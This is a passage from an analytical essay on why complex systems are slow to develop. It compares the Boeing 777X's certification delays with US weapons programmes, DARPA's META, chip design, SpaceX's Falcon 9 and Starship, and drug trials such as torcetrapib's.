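Boeing then asked the FAA to authorise a small number of certification flights. The FAA refused on 13 May 2021, after nine months of meetings on whether the aircraft was ready. AviationPros and Skift describe several objections in its letter:

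- Boeing had not shown that it had made all the corrections that followed from its investigation of the pitch event. The fix was due in a large software update, along with fixes for many other problems, and the date of that update kept slipping.
- Boeing was still proposing changes to the electronics that move the control surfaces, and the FAA wanted evidence that these would not introduce new kinds of failure.
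- The software for the Common Core System, a set of computers that many of the aircraft's systems share, was incomplete. Boeing had not supplied a preliminary safety assessment.
- The supplier's safety analysis of that system had too little peer review and reused data from the Boeing 787 incorrectly.

The shared computers save weight and wiring, but they connect systems that used to be separate, so their designers have to show that a fault in one program cannot disturb another. GE developed the 777X's version from the one it made for the 787. Reusing a proven component should save time, but its safety depends partly on the aircraft around it, so the evidence that the computer is safe is harder to reuse than the computer itself.

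These objections support several explanations for the delay. The late changes are rework, and the missing assessment and poor peer review are management failures. The FAA's refusal to accept a promised software fix may also reflect its experience with the MAX. An FAA official told the Seattle Times that the problems would have deserved rigorous attention even without the crashes. The official spoke anonymously and had an interest in defending the agency, but any regulator would find it hard to ignore unfinished software and a missing safety assessment.

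The FAA predicted certification in mid to late 2023, but it didn't authorise even the first certification flights until July 2024, more than three years after the letter.

### Cracks in the engine mounts

A month after those flights began, Boeing stopped flying its test aircraft. During scheduled maintenance, mechanics had found a severed thrust link on the third test aircraft, which had flown for five and a half hours from Kona, Hawaii, on 16 August. Inspectors then found cracks in the same structure on other test aircraft, according to The Air Current's *Boeing grounds 777X test fleet after failure of key engine mounting structure*.

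A thrust link carries an engine's push to the structure that holds the engine to the wing. Each engine has two links so that it stays attached if one breaks, according to View from the Wing. GE said that its engine was not at fault. The link was custom-designed for the 777-9, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing Halts 777X Test Flights Over Cracks in Crucial Part* (2024), so Boeing had no service record from other aircraft to show how long it would last.

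The test aircraft had been flying for more than four years before anyone found the break. Some faults appear only after many hours of real loads and vibration.

Test flights resumed in January 2025, after a pause of about five months. Boeing's machinists were on strike for 53 days of that period, but the cracks had already stopped the flights, so adding the two delays together would overstate the total.

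### A delay without a new fault

The October 2025 delay is the best evidence that approval itself takes time. Boeing had expected to start the next major phase of certification flights in the third quarter, but the FAA had not yet authorised it. Boeing's managers said there were "no new issues" with the aircraft or its engines, according to Aviation News Online's *Boeing narrows third-quarter losses, 777X delays impact earnings*.

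Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, said the 777X was the first aircraft the company had taken through phased authorisation. Boeing had to learn what analysis the FAA wanted for each phase, and the FAA took longer than expected to review it. Ortberg declined to blame the agency and called the process a learning experience for both sides. If he is right, later aircraft should lose less time in phased authorisation.

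Boeing (2025) delayed the first delivery by a year and recorded a charge of $4.9 billion. Part of the charge was for rework, according to Statementdog's summary of the earnings call, *波音 (BA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Boeing had started building aircraft for customers long before the design was final. It now has to update these early aircraft, at least 17 of which had left the factory by June 2021. Aviation Week's *Emirates Plans To Reject Early-Build Boeing 777-9s* reported in July 2026 that Emirates would refuse the first ten built for it. Early production would have saved time if certification had gone to plan, but each delay gave Boeing more finished aircraft to modify.

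### The GE9X seal

In February 2026 GE Aerospace disclosed that the mid-seal in the GE9X, the 777X's engine, might not last as long as it should. Seals in a jet engine limit how much air and hot gas leaks between its sections, and the mid-seal connects the front and rear of the engine. The FAA had certified the engine in 2020, and the aircraft's certification flights were well under way.

KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*, a Reuters report from September, gives most of the sequence:

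1. In February GE was investigating the possible problem. Tests showed that the seal was less durable than the company had expected.
2. By April it had found the root cause and was finalising a fix. It saw no need to change the engine's schedule.
3. GE redesigned the seal, tested the new version itself and began sending Boeing engines fitted with it in the third quarter. The first left in August, according to airliners.de's *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*.
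4. In mid-September the new seal still lacked FAA approval. GE expected it within the next few months.

GE took about two months after the disclosure to identify the cause and about four more to redesign, test and ship the part. It was still awaiting approval a month later. Better design software might have shortened the redesign, but it could not have replaced the durability tests or the FAA's review.

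Approving the seal separately limits how much of the aircraft has to be certified again. GE has to show that the new part is safe in the engine, but Boeing does not have to repeat the certification of the wing or the flight controls. Rahul Ghai, GE's chief financial officer, said Boeing could also keep using the old seal for the certification work in progress, including the approvals it needs before ETOPS testing.

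The ETOPS flights themselves may depend more on the new seal. They are meant to show that the engine is reliable enough for long flights, and testing it with a seal that GE is about to replace would provide weaker evidence of that. In June 2026 the timing of these tests was still unknown, though Ortberg said they would not delay deliveries, according to Aviation Week's *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing*.

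In September the two companies described the effect of the seal differently. Ortberg told a conference that some tests could slip into 2027 because the engine had not yet been approved, though he still planned to deliver the first aircraft that year. A day later Ghai said he was confident that the seal would not delay entry into service. Both could be right if the schedule had a few months to spare. If Emirates now receives its first aircraft late in 2027 instead of in May or June, the seal may account for some of the delay. But Clark did not blame it, and said that Boeing was still vague about its delivery plans.

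### Why the original 777 was faster

Boeing launched the original 777 in October 1990 and first flew it in June 1994, and it entered service in June 1995. If the first 777X arrives at the end of 2027, it will have taken about 14 years, nine and a half years longer than the original. Only about two and a half of those extra years came before the first flight. Boeing had planned for most of those two and a half years from the start, since its 2013 schedule allowed more time than the whole original programme took.

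Interactions between parts do not explain the other seven years well. The original 777 had a new fuselage, wing and engines, and it was Boeing's first airliner with electronic flight controls, whereas the 777X's designers began with a working aircraft. The 777X does have more software and more shared computing, which could make it more tightly coupled in some respects.

Comparing Boeing's test programmes gives a better idea of what changed. The times for the first three aircraft below come from AviationPros. The MAX 10 first flew in June 2021, and the FAA certified it in October 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026).

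| Aircraft | Year of first flight | Months from first flight to certification |
|---|---|---|
| 777 | 1994 | 10 |
| 787 | 2009 | 20 |
| 737 MAX 8 | 2016 | 13 |
| 737 MAX 10 | 2021 | 64 |
| 777-9 | 2020 | More than 82 by December 2026 |

The MAX 10 is a longer version of the MAX 8, yet it took 51 months more to certify. The 777-9 has so far taken 72 months more than the original 777. If the stricter regime after the crashes caused all of the MAX 10's extra time and delayed the 777-9 by the same amount, it would explain about 70% of the 777-9's extra time. That share is probably too high, because Boeing also had to correct an engine anti-icing system on the MAX that could overheat. But the 777X has more new features for the FAA to review, which could make the share higher.

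Airbus's experience also suggests that stricter regulators were only part of the cause. Airbus obtained European certification for the A321XLR, a long-range version of an existing jet, 25 months after its first flight in June 2022, even though European regulators had also become more demanding and examined the jet's new fuel tank closely. Boeing's longer delays are therefore probably partly due to its own engineering and management, and to the FAA's loss of trust in the company.

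The pandemic makes the early delays harder to interpret. In 2021 airlines had almost no immediate use for such a large aircraft, and Boeing had cut the number it expected to sell from 350 to 191. Being late therefore hurt Boeing less than usual, and it had less reason to spend heavily to catch up. But air travel had largely recovered before the first certification flights in July 2024, so weak demand cannot explain the delays since then. The machinists' strike lasted less than two months, so it can explain only part of them.

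The faults Boeing found would have taken time to correct under any regulator. But the aircraft comparisons together suggest that the largest change since the 1990s was in the evidence the FAA required and how well prepared Boeing was to supply it. Boeing's poor preparation and the FAA's stricter review also compounded the delay, because a regulator that has lost trust in a company asks for more proof, which takes longer to provide when the design is unfinished.

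## Military vehicles, microchips and rockets: attempts to develop complex machines faster

Much of the 777X's delay came from satisfying the FAA. The US armed services approve their own aircraft, ships and vehicles for use, so they have no equivalent outside regulator. They have also recorded the schedules of hundreds of programmes since the 1960s, while rules, budgets and managers changed many times. Their history is therefore useful for finding other causes of delay.

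### How long weapons take

Analysts usually measure development time from the Pentagon's approval of full-scale engineering to initial operational capability, when the first unit can use and maintain the new system. Tate (2016), in *Acquisition Cycle Time*, measured about 100 major programmes this way for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. The median time was about eight years and had not changed since the late 1980s for any type of weapon. Dwyer (2020), in *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs*, found a median of 6.6 years across over 200 programmes going back to 1963, again with no upward trend among weapons already in service.

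Many officials and members of Congress believe that weapons take longer to develop than they used to. Tate attributes this belief to the most expensive programmes, which have become slower and get the most attention. The F-35 fighter and the V-22 tilt-rotor aircraft both took far longer than the median programme in Dwyer's data.

The newest figures look worse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's largest programmes every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) put the average expected time at just over 12 years.

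| Source | Programmes | Time to first operational use |
|---|---|---|
| Tate | About 100, in service since the late 1980s | Median about 8 years |
| Dwyer | Over 200, begun 1963–2015 | Median 6.6 years, mean 6.9 |
| GAO | 43 already in service | Mean 11 years |
| GAO | 17 not yet in service | Expected mean 12.4 years |

Some of the gap comes from the way GAO counts. It averages the development times of the programmes in the Pentagon's portfolio in a given year, and slow programmes stay in the portfolio longer. If the Pentagon started one five-year programme and one fifteen-year programme every year, the average programme would take ten years. But at any moment five short programmes and fifteen long ones would be in development, and those 20 would average 12.5 years. Dwyer also counted later variants of a weapon separately, and variants tend to be quick to develop.

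These differences may not explain the whole gap. Dwyer found that unfinished programmes were expected to take longer than finished ones had taken. GAO also expects more delays, because six programmes have no current delivery date and eight others postponed tests or production decisions in the past year without officially changing their delivery dates. Weapons may therefore have become slower to develop in the past decade, but GAO's average does not establish this.

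All these averages leave out programmes that never delivered a weapon. The Marine Corps has wanted a fast amphibious troop carrier since 1995. It cancelled its first attempt, and in 2016 Tate reported that the Corps did not expect to have one before 2025.

The U.S. Navy based its Constellation frigate on an existing European design to save time, then changed so much of it to meet American requirements that little of the original remained. The shipyard began building the first ship before the design was complete, and in November 2025 the Navy cut its order from 20 ships to two. GAO blames the program's problems on years of design instability.

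### What predicts a late weapon

The best evidence that more complex machines take longer to develop comes from space probes. Gene Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, a research centre for US space programmes, scored the complexity of probes based on features such as instruments, propulsion and data links. Tate reports that probes with higher scores consistently took longer to develop. Nearly all the missions that failed, wholly or partly, were ones that NASA had tried to finish faster than seemed possible given their scores.

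The evidence on weapons is weaker. Tate counted each programme's formal performance requirements and found that programmes with more of them took longer, but only when defence budgets were growing. He suspects the count partly measures bureaucracy. Dwyer found that upgrades were faster than new designs and that satellites were the slowest type of system. Engineers can rarely upgrade a satellite after launch, so they have to get more of the design right beforehand.

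Both authors also found that programmes with optimistic schedules slip more. Tate measured optimism by comparing the forecast with the average time for the same type of weapon. If the average is eight years and the forecast is six, the programme is (8 − 6)/8 = 25% optimistic. The average slip was larger than the optimism, and he wondered whether optimism was a symptom of a deeper problem.

Some of that difference arises because the slip is calculated as a percentage of the shorter forecast. If the six-year programme takes the usual eight years, it has slipped by two years out of six, or 33%.

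Dwyer's results suggest that optimism matters less than her summary implies. She reports an expected slip of 26% for a programme that is 10% optimistic, but her equation predicts a slip of almost 25% for a programme with no optimism. Optimism accounts for only about 3% of the variation in slips. An unrealistic forecast will be missed, but the weapon might have taken just as long to develop with a realistic one.

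#### Paperwork and software

Dwyer concludes that oversight does not appreciably slow military programmes down, although reformers often blame paperwork for delays. Programmes that began when the Pentagon's central office supervised the services closely reached operation an average of 15.6 months sooner than those that began under looser supervision. Dwyer also cites an earlier GAO study of 24 programmes, in which staff took an average of two years to complete the steps for a single milestone review. Presumably engineers can continue with other work while their colleagues prepare for the review.

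Her comparison cannot isolate the effect of supervision, because other things also changed between those periods. Still, it suggests that paperwork was probably not the main cause of the long schedules. The 777X seems to have been different, because its test crews could not start a phase of certification flights until the FAA had approved the paperwork for it.

Software may set a minimum development time. Tate plotted the predictions of a standard formula for the length of software projects against recent weapons programmes. The curve ran just below the fastest programmes of each size, so hardly any finished sooner than the formula predicted for their software alone. The formula has more than 20 adjustable settings, and Tate chose values slightly above average, so the close fit could be partly luck. Steve Jolly, an engineer at Lockheed Martin, suggested that software might have this effect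 because it now affects every part of a spacecraft, so teams can no longer develop it as a separate subsystem.

Dwyer concludes that major weapons may have a development "speed limit" that the Pentagon can exceed only by asking for simpler ones. Such limits can apparently change. According to figures from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, development times since 1965 have risen from about four years to seven for commercial aircraft but fallen from about seven years to two for cars and other commercial vehicles.

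### META: designing vehicles like microchips

In 2010 DARPA began META, a programme that aimed to develop military vehicles five times faster. It was part of a larger effort, Adaptive Vehicle Make, that also covered manufacturing. DARPA took the microchip industry as its example to follow, because the number of transistors on a chip had grown enormously without a similar rise in development time.

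*Systems Engineering and the META Program*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a paper by Olivier de Weck, who studied the method. It was meant to save time in three ways:

1. Engineers compare whole layouts against a few high-level requirements, without waiting for anyone to write the detailed ones.
2. They build each layout from a library of trusted component models. The model of an engine, for example, might include its weight, shape, torque and waste heat.
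3. Software looks for conflicts between the components before anyone builds them, using simulation and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a design meets its specification.

If the library contains 20 engines, 20 gearboxes and 20 cooling systems, there are 8,000 combinations. A quick calculation of weight and size might eliminate most of them, and slower simulations could then test the rest for overheating or vibration. If the engineers later need a heavier battery, the software repeats the checks and lists the brakes and suspensions that still work. Each round of rework takes hours instead of months, although the parts still affect one another.

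DARPA tried the tools in a public contest in early 2013. More than 1,000 people in over 200 teams competed to design the drivetrain of an amphibious vehicle much like the one the Marine Corps wanted, and the winners received $1 million. DARPA had planned further contests for the hull and then the complete vehicle, but never held them. It passed the tools on to a manufacturing institute in Chicago, and Adaptive Vehicle Make ended without producing a vehicle.

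The main measured result came from De Weck's paper, which compared a simulated META project with the actual history of the same project under traditional methods. The simulated project was 4.4 times faster. That figure depends on how many faults the software was assumed to catch early. The contest could not test this assumption, because designing a drivetrain on a computer leaves out integration and road tests and does not reveal most of the faults that appear late.

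The method also depends on its library of component models. Someone has to build and measure a component before its model is trustworthy, and a new weapon often needs components that nobody has built yet. Even familiar parts can be hard to model, as General Motors found with the heat in its brakes.

DARPA stopped before trying the method on a vehicle, so it could still work, but nobody has shown a fivefold gain on a real machine.

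### How engineers combine billions of transistors

Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, too many for engineers to place individually. Chip designers instead work with standard cells, small ready-made circuits. One cell might output a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, and another might store a single bit. Specialists design each cell once and record how fast it switches and how much power it uses at different temperatures and voltages.

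Chip designers follow design rules, which specify limits such as the narrowest wire and the smallest gap that the factory can make reliably. If a layout obeys the rules, the chip should come out as drawn, so its designers don't need to understand the chemistry of the manufacturing process.

A typical digital design then goes through four stages:

1. Engineers describe what the chip should do in a language similar to a programming language.
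2. A program translates the description into standard cells.
3. Another program places the cells and routes the wires between them.
4. Checking programs compare the layout with the design rules and the original description, and test whether every signal arrives on time.

The timing check is manageable because most chips run on a clock. In a 3-gigahertz chip, a signal has a third of a nanosecond to travel from one storage cell to the next. As long as it settles before the next tick, its behaviour before then doesn't matter. Software can therefore check each path separately, without simulating every combination of inputs to the whole chip. The burglar in Simon's parable has a similar advantage, because he can set each dial of the safe separately.

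These checks cannot show whether the engineers specified the right behaviour. In a 2024 survey for Siemens, which sells chip design software, the first manufactured version was good enough for production in only 14% of projects. In the rest, engineers had to correct the design and have the chip manufactured again, which usually takes months. Chips are easier to assemble from parts than vehicles, but developing them also involves rework and slow test cycles.

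### Whitney's objection

Years before META, Daniel Whitney argued that mechanical designers could not copy this method. He attributed the microprocessor's advantage over cars and airliners to the low power of its signals. Low power also explains why a chip's parts hardly disturb each other once connected.

In a simple electrical circuit, for example, a source with internal resistance r feeds a load with resistance R, and the load receives a share R/(r + R) of the source's voltage. If R is 100 times r, the share is 99%. Doubling the load's resistance raises it only to 99.5%, so the source's designer can ignore the change. But when R is 100 times r, the load receives only about 4% of the power that the source could supply. To get the maximum power, the designer has to make R equal to r. The load then receives 50% of the voltage, and doubling its resistance raises that to 67%.

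Chip designers can connect parts in a way that transfers little power because they only need to know whether a signal is a 1 or a 0. Engine and propeller designers need the power, so they have to match the two parts, and changing the propeller then changes how the engine runs. Whitney argues that this dependence and the side effects of high power come from physics, so better software would not remove them.

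Chips provide some support for this, because they have become more like engines as they have come to use more power. Until about 2005, manufacturers could make transistors smaller and faster without the chips producing much more heat per square millimetre. After that, heat became one of the main limits on chip design. The largest AI processors now use around 1,000 watts, and their designers have to plan the circuits, power supply and cooling together.

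But low power does not guarantee that a system is easy to develop. The Pentagon's new ground control system for GPS satellites, known as OCX, consists mostly of software and ordinary computers. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on it, and in late 2025 its acquisition executive recommended cancelling the system. GAO had criticised the programme for paying too little attention to users' feedback, which left it with a growing list of unresolved problems. Management may therefore explain much of the delay, but a theory based only on power would not have predicted that OCX would take longer to develop than most fighter jets.

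Whitney's argument also doesn't rule out modular machines. The Army created HIMARS, a mobile rocket launcher, by putting an existing launcher on an existing five-ton truck. Tate lists it among the weapons the Pentagon can get quickly, along with new modules for ships that have spare space, power and cooling. Engineers can install a new radar that draws more power without redesigning the generator, so the spare capacity serves the same purpose as the 100-to-1 ratio in the circuit.

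Room for future upgrades adds weight and expense. Tate notes that a platform with enough of it takes a long time to develop and may at first be no better than the one it replaces. Truck designers can usually accept some extra weight, but rocket designers can accept very little. Whitney is therefore right that high-power machines are harder to divide into modules, but the difficulty depends on how much performance the designers are willing to give up.

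### Falcon 9

SpaceX takes almost the opposite approach from META's. It builds a prototype early, flies it, and uses the failures to find out which parts conflict.

SpaceX announced the Falcon 9 rocket in September 2005 and first launched it in June 2010. Regular cargo flights to the International Space Station began in October 2012, about seven years after the announcement. That is close to the median for a Pentagon programme, even though SpaceX had already been developing the engine for a smaller rocket, Falcon 1, whose first three launches failed.

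Falcon 9's cost was more unusual than its development time. SpaceX spent about $300 million developing the rocket. In 2011 NASA used its standard cost model to estimate that the same rocket would have cost the agency about $4 billion under its traditional methods and $1.7 billion under a more commercial approach. The difference between those two estimates is more than 60% of the gap between $4 billion and SpaceX's actual spending. Both estimates are rough because NASA based the model on past government projects. But they suggest that contracts and management strongly affect the cost of developing a rocket, while Falcon 9's schedule suggests that they affect the time less.

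SpaceX also found a cheap way to learn how to land and reuse Falcon 9's first stage. The company tried to land the stage after it had done its job, instead of letting it fall into the sea. Several stages crashed before the first successful landing in December 2015. Each crash cost SpaceX little, because the company would have lost the stage anyway and the customer's satellite was already on its way.

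### Starship

Starship is a much larger rocket, and SpaceX intends to reuse both of its stages, the Super Heavy booster and the upper stage. Between 2019 and 2021, the company flew prototypes of the upper stage 11 times without the booster. Five of these flights reached an altitude of about ten kilometres, and only the last of those five prototypes survived. The complete rocket first flew in April 2023, for four minutes.

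| Version | Flights | Dates | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | April 2023 – November 2024 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | January – October 2025 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | May – November 2026 | 4 | 0 |

SpaceX launched a complete Starship every three months on average. Boeing found cracks in the 777-9's engine mounts almost five years after the plane's first flight. A rocket's faults often appear sooner than an airliner's, because a rocket runs close to its limits and either works or breaks within a few minutes.

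SpaceX redesigned the upper stage, but version 2 did worse than version 1. On its first flight, the new stage vibrated several times more strongly than it had in ground tests, causing propellant leaks and a fire, and it broke up. Whitney's argument predicts this kind of side effect.

Version 3 of Starship has the best record so far. On its first flight, in May 2026, one of the booster's 33 engines shut down during the climb and others failed on the way back, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). Astronomy's *SpaceX launches Starship test flight ‘lucky number 13’* (2026) reported that the next flight, in July, achieved nearly everything SpaceX had planned. In September Starship reached orbit for the first time and released working satellites.

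The 15th flight began on 13 November. The upper stage orbited the Earth 14 times, and the launch tower's arms caught it when it returned the next day. But the booster exploded over the Gulf of Mexico soon after launch, according to Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026). CBS News' *SpaceX launches milestone Starship flight to demonstrate full reusability of orbit-class rocket* (2026) reported before the attempt that SpaceX planned to catch both stages. The table counts this flight as a success, so "success" in the table does not mean that the whole rocket worked.

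Short test cycles have not made Starship quick to develop. SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, presented an early version of the design in September 2016, ten years before the first working payload reached orbit. In September 2019 he said that Starship could reach orbit within six months, but it took seven years. NASA developed the Saturn V Moon rocket in less time with far more ground testing. It approved the rocket in January 1962, first launched it in November 1967 and put astronauts on its third flight, in December 1968. However, NASA had a much larger budget and did not need the rocket to land.

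#### When prototypes can fail

SpaceX can develop Starship by building and breaking prototypes because it can tolerate losing them. The company builds the rockets in series, mostly from stainless steel, so the next one is often nearly ready when the last one explodes. Sensors send back data until the rocket fails. Nobody is on board, and the authorities clear people, ships and aircraft from the danger area before each launch.

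The FAA also regulates rockets differently from airliners. It has to find that an airliner is safe for passengers, but for an uncrewed rocket it mainly has to find that a launch will not endanger other people or their property. SpaceX can therefore launch a Starship that it expects to lose.

The regulator can still delay the next test. After the first flight scattered concrete from the launch pad, SpaceX had to complete dozens of corrective actions, and the second flight took place seven months later. In July 2026 the company could not fly again until the FAA closed its investigation of the May flight, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16* (2026).

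Developers cannot find flaws by letting early versions fail if those failures would kill people. Boeing could not test the 777X by flying passengers on early versions until some failed. It can test without passengers, but its test aircraft carry pilots and cost far too much to destroy in large numbers.

Prototypes are also better at revealing common faults than at showing that rare ones are absent. If each launch of Starship's third version has the same probability, p, of failure, the chance of four successes in a row is (1 − p)⁴, which is still about 5% when p is 0.53. Four successes therefore cannot rule out a 50% failure rate. They are good evidence that the design is improving, but showing that it is safe enough for passengers would take far more evidence.

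Collecting that evidence also conflicts with how SpaceX improves its rockets. The company changes the design after almost every test, and each change makes earlier flights less informative about the next one. NASA dealt with this problem when it prepared to put astronauts on Falcon 9.

In September 2016 a Falcon 9 exploded on its launch pad during fuelling. SpaceX had started using colder, denser oxygen so that more would fit in the tank. Some of it became trapped in the wrapping of a helium bottle inside the tank and ignited. SpaceX redesigned the bottles, and NASA required seven flights of the rocket's final version, with its design essentially frozen, before astronauts could use it. The first crew flew in May 2020, almost ten years after Falcon 9's first launch and after more than 80 uncrewed flights. Part of the wait was for the crew capsule, which was delayed by separate problems and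 exploded during a ground test in 2019.

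## Medicines and the human body

Drug companies cannot adjust a molecule once it enters human trials, because changing even a few atoms produces a different drug and most of the testing has to start again. This is a stricter version of NASA's rule that SpaceX fly Falcon 9 seven times with a frozen design before the rocket carried astronauts. Developing a medicine therefore involves little of the rework that delayed the 777X. If a drug interacts with the body in an unexpected and harmful way, its maker usually abandons the project.

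### A system without drawings

Biologists have a nearly complete list of the body's genes, about 20,000 of which code for proteins. But nobody has a complete design structure matrix showing which proteins affect which. Much of the evidence about these interactions comes from mice or from cells in a dish.

Many links between proteins are alternative routes to the same result. The cancer drug vemurafenib blocks a faulty form of BRAF, a protein that signals cells to divide. It shrinks tumours in about half of melanoma patients whose cancer has this fault. Some bowel cancers have the same fault, but in one trial the drug shrank tumours in only one of 21 patients. In bowel cells, blocking BRAF stops the cell from suppressing a second protein, EGFR, which then restarts the signal to divide by another route. For these bowel cancers, doctors now add a drug that blocks EGFR.

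The body also counteracts changes. When a drug widens the arteries and blood pressure falls, the heart speeds up and the kidneys retain salt and water, which raises the pressure again. Suppose the drug alone would lower the pressure by D, but the body's correction reduces the fall to F. If the correction is G times F, then F = D − GF, so F = D/(1 + G). If D is 20 units and G is 3, the pressure falls by only 5 units. Doctors can add a second drug that makes the kidneys release salt, but they have to watch for interactions between the two drugs.

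People also respond differently to the same drug. Codeine relieves pain only after a liver enzyme turns it into morphine. Some people have an enzyme that barely works and get little relief, while others convert the drug so quickly that a normal dose can stop their breathing. A test on a few similar volunteers could miss both groups.

### Torcetrapib

Doctors have known since the 1970s that people with more HDL, or "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, while people with more LDL, or "bad" cholesterol, have more. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to particles such as LDL. *Unravelling HDL* cites population studies in which people who inherited a less active form of CETP had more HDL and less heart disease. Blocking CETP also protected the arteries of rabbits, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*.

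The drug company Pfizer developed torcetrapib to block CETP in people. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* reports that the drug raised HDL by up to 90% in healthy volunteers. Pfizer then had consistent evidence from genetics, animals and human blood tests.

Pfizer began a trial called ILLUMINATE to find out whether torcetrapib prevented heart attacks. Between August 2004 and December 2005, it enrolled 15,067 people at high risk. Half took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, a standard LDL-lowering drug, and the other half took atorvastatin alone. Pfizer planned to follow both groups for about four and a half years.

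Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 72% and lowered LDL cholesterol by about 25%. In engineering terms, it passed verification because it changed cholesterol as its designers had specified, but it failed validation because people who took it died at a higher rate than those who didn't.

An independent board reviewed the deaths every month. In early November 2006 it told Pfizer there was no reason to stop the trial, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). On 1 December the board counted 82 deaths among people taking torcetrapib and 51 among the other participants, the trade publication Pink Sheet (2006) reported. Pfizer ended the trial and the drug's development the next day.

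If torcetrapib had no effect on survival, a split as uneven as 82 deaths to 51 would occur less than 1% of the time. A trial with a tenth as many people would have produced about eight deaths against five, and chance alone gives a split at least that uneven more than half the time. The final count was 93 deaths against 59, or 1.2% of one group and 0.8% of the other. Pfizer needed thousands of patients to detect such a small difference.

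#### Why the drug failed

The leading explanation for the extra deaths is an off-target effect, one that does not come from the drug's action on its intended target. Torcetrapib raised levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium and lose potassium. It also raised systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, by about 5 millimetres of mercury. The drug raises blood pressure even in rats, which have no CETP, so that effect cannot come from blocking CETP. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers predict human doses, attributes the deaths to these changes.

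The trial's data make that less certain. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose most had a lower death rate than the rest, and that nobody has conclusively established the cause.

*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that off-target effects are unlikely to explain the whole failure, because they would have had to cancel a large expected benefit and also cause the extra deaths. That argument assumes the extra HDL should have brought a large benefit. The review's other evidence is stronger. A second CETP drug, dalcetrapib, raised HDL without raising blood pressure, and it did not reduce cardiovascular deaths either. A third, anacetrapib, cut major coronary events by 9% in a trial of 30,000 people, about as much as its effect on LDL would predict. Pfizer was therefore probably wrong about the benefit of raising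 HDL, and it also chose a molecule with harmful off-target effects.

Researchers have since looked for ways to detect such harm sooner. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* measured proteins in stored blood from the trial and found a risk score based on them worsened within three months of patients starting torcetrapib. A reliable score of this kind could shorten a test cycle from years to months. But these researchers already knew the drug was harmful, and doctors had also trusted HDL, another blood measurement, to predict heart attacks.

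### From target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that researchers hope to block or activate. Chemists look for compounds that bind to it, make many variants of the best ones, and test the remaining candidates in cells and animals. ASPE, the planning office of the US health department, gives an average of 31 months for this non-clinical work and 95 months for the clinical phase. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counts from the first idea and puts the total at about 14 years, of which eight to ten fall between the first human trial and approval.

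The largest recent dataset on failures, from the data company Citeline, covers 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the success rates below. The average times come from the previous edition, which covered 2011 to 2020. The numbers of people are typical ranges from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator.

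| Stage | Main question | People | Years | Success rate | Left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20–100 | 2.3 | 47% | 470 |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | 3.6 | 28% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | Does it work, and is it safe, in many patients? | 300–3,000 | 3.3 | 55% | 72 |
| Review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | – | 1.3 | 92% | 67 |

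A company has to start about 15 programmes in human trials for each approval. More programmes fail in Phase 2 than in any other phase because it is usually the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. By then the molecule has usually reached its target and passed a basic safety check, so many of these failures mean that researchers misunderstood the disease.

The 6.7% overall success rate somewhat overstates the difficulty. Citeline counts a drug once for each disease, so a drug that fails against two cancers and works against a third counts as two failures and a success. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted each drug once and found an average success rate of 14.3% at leading companies. Some failures are also drugs that companies dropped because a competitor was ahead. The rate varies by disease, from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.5% for respiratory ones, according to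 In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*.

### What patients and companies wait for

Some of the ten years is spent waiting for biological effects to appear. A psoriasis drug can clear the skin in 16 weeks, but a drug that slows scarring of the lungs may need a year to show a clear effect. Regulators also generally want six months of dosing in rats and nine in a larger animal before people take a drug for long periods. Analysing the results faster does not shorten these periods.

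Other waits are statistical. In a trial with two equal groups, the number of heart attacks or other outcomes needed is roughly

d = 42/(ln h)²,

where h is the rate of outcomes with the drug divided by the rate without it. This gives a 90% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. A drug that halves the risk needs 87 outcomes, and one that cuts it by a fifth needs 844. If 3% of participants have an outcome each year, a trial of 15,000 people collects 844 in just under two years, but a trial of 3,000 needs more than nine.

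A bigger trial saves time only if the company can find the patients. ILLUMINATE took 16 months to enrol its participants. The median for trials in 2025 was almost the same, at 16.3 months, according to Brian O'Dwyer, an executive at the research company IQVIA, in *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

Most of the administrative waiting happens between trials and at the end. After each trial, the company analyses the data, decides whether to continue, raises money, agrees the next design with regulators and signs contracts with hospitals. These gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). O'Dwyer considers them one of the largest opportunities to save time, though IQVIA sells services that would help to shorten them.

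The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug in about a year and on a priority one in eight months. Review takes 1.3 of the 10.5 years in the table, so development would still take more than nine years without it. Regulators also affect the rest of the schedule, because they decide how much evidence a company must collect.

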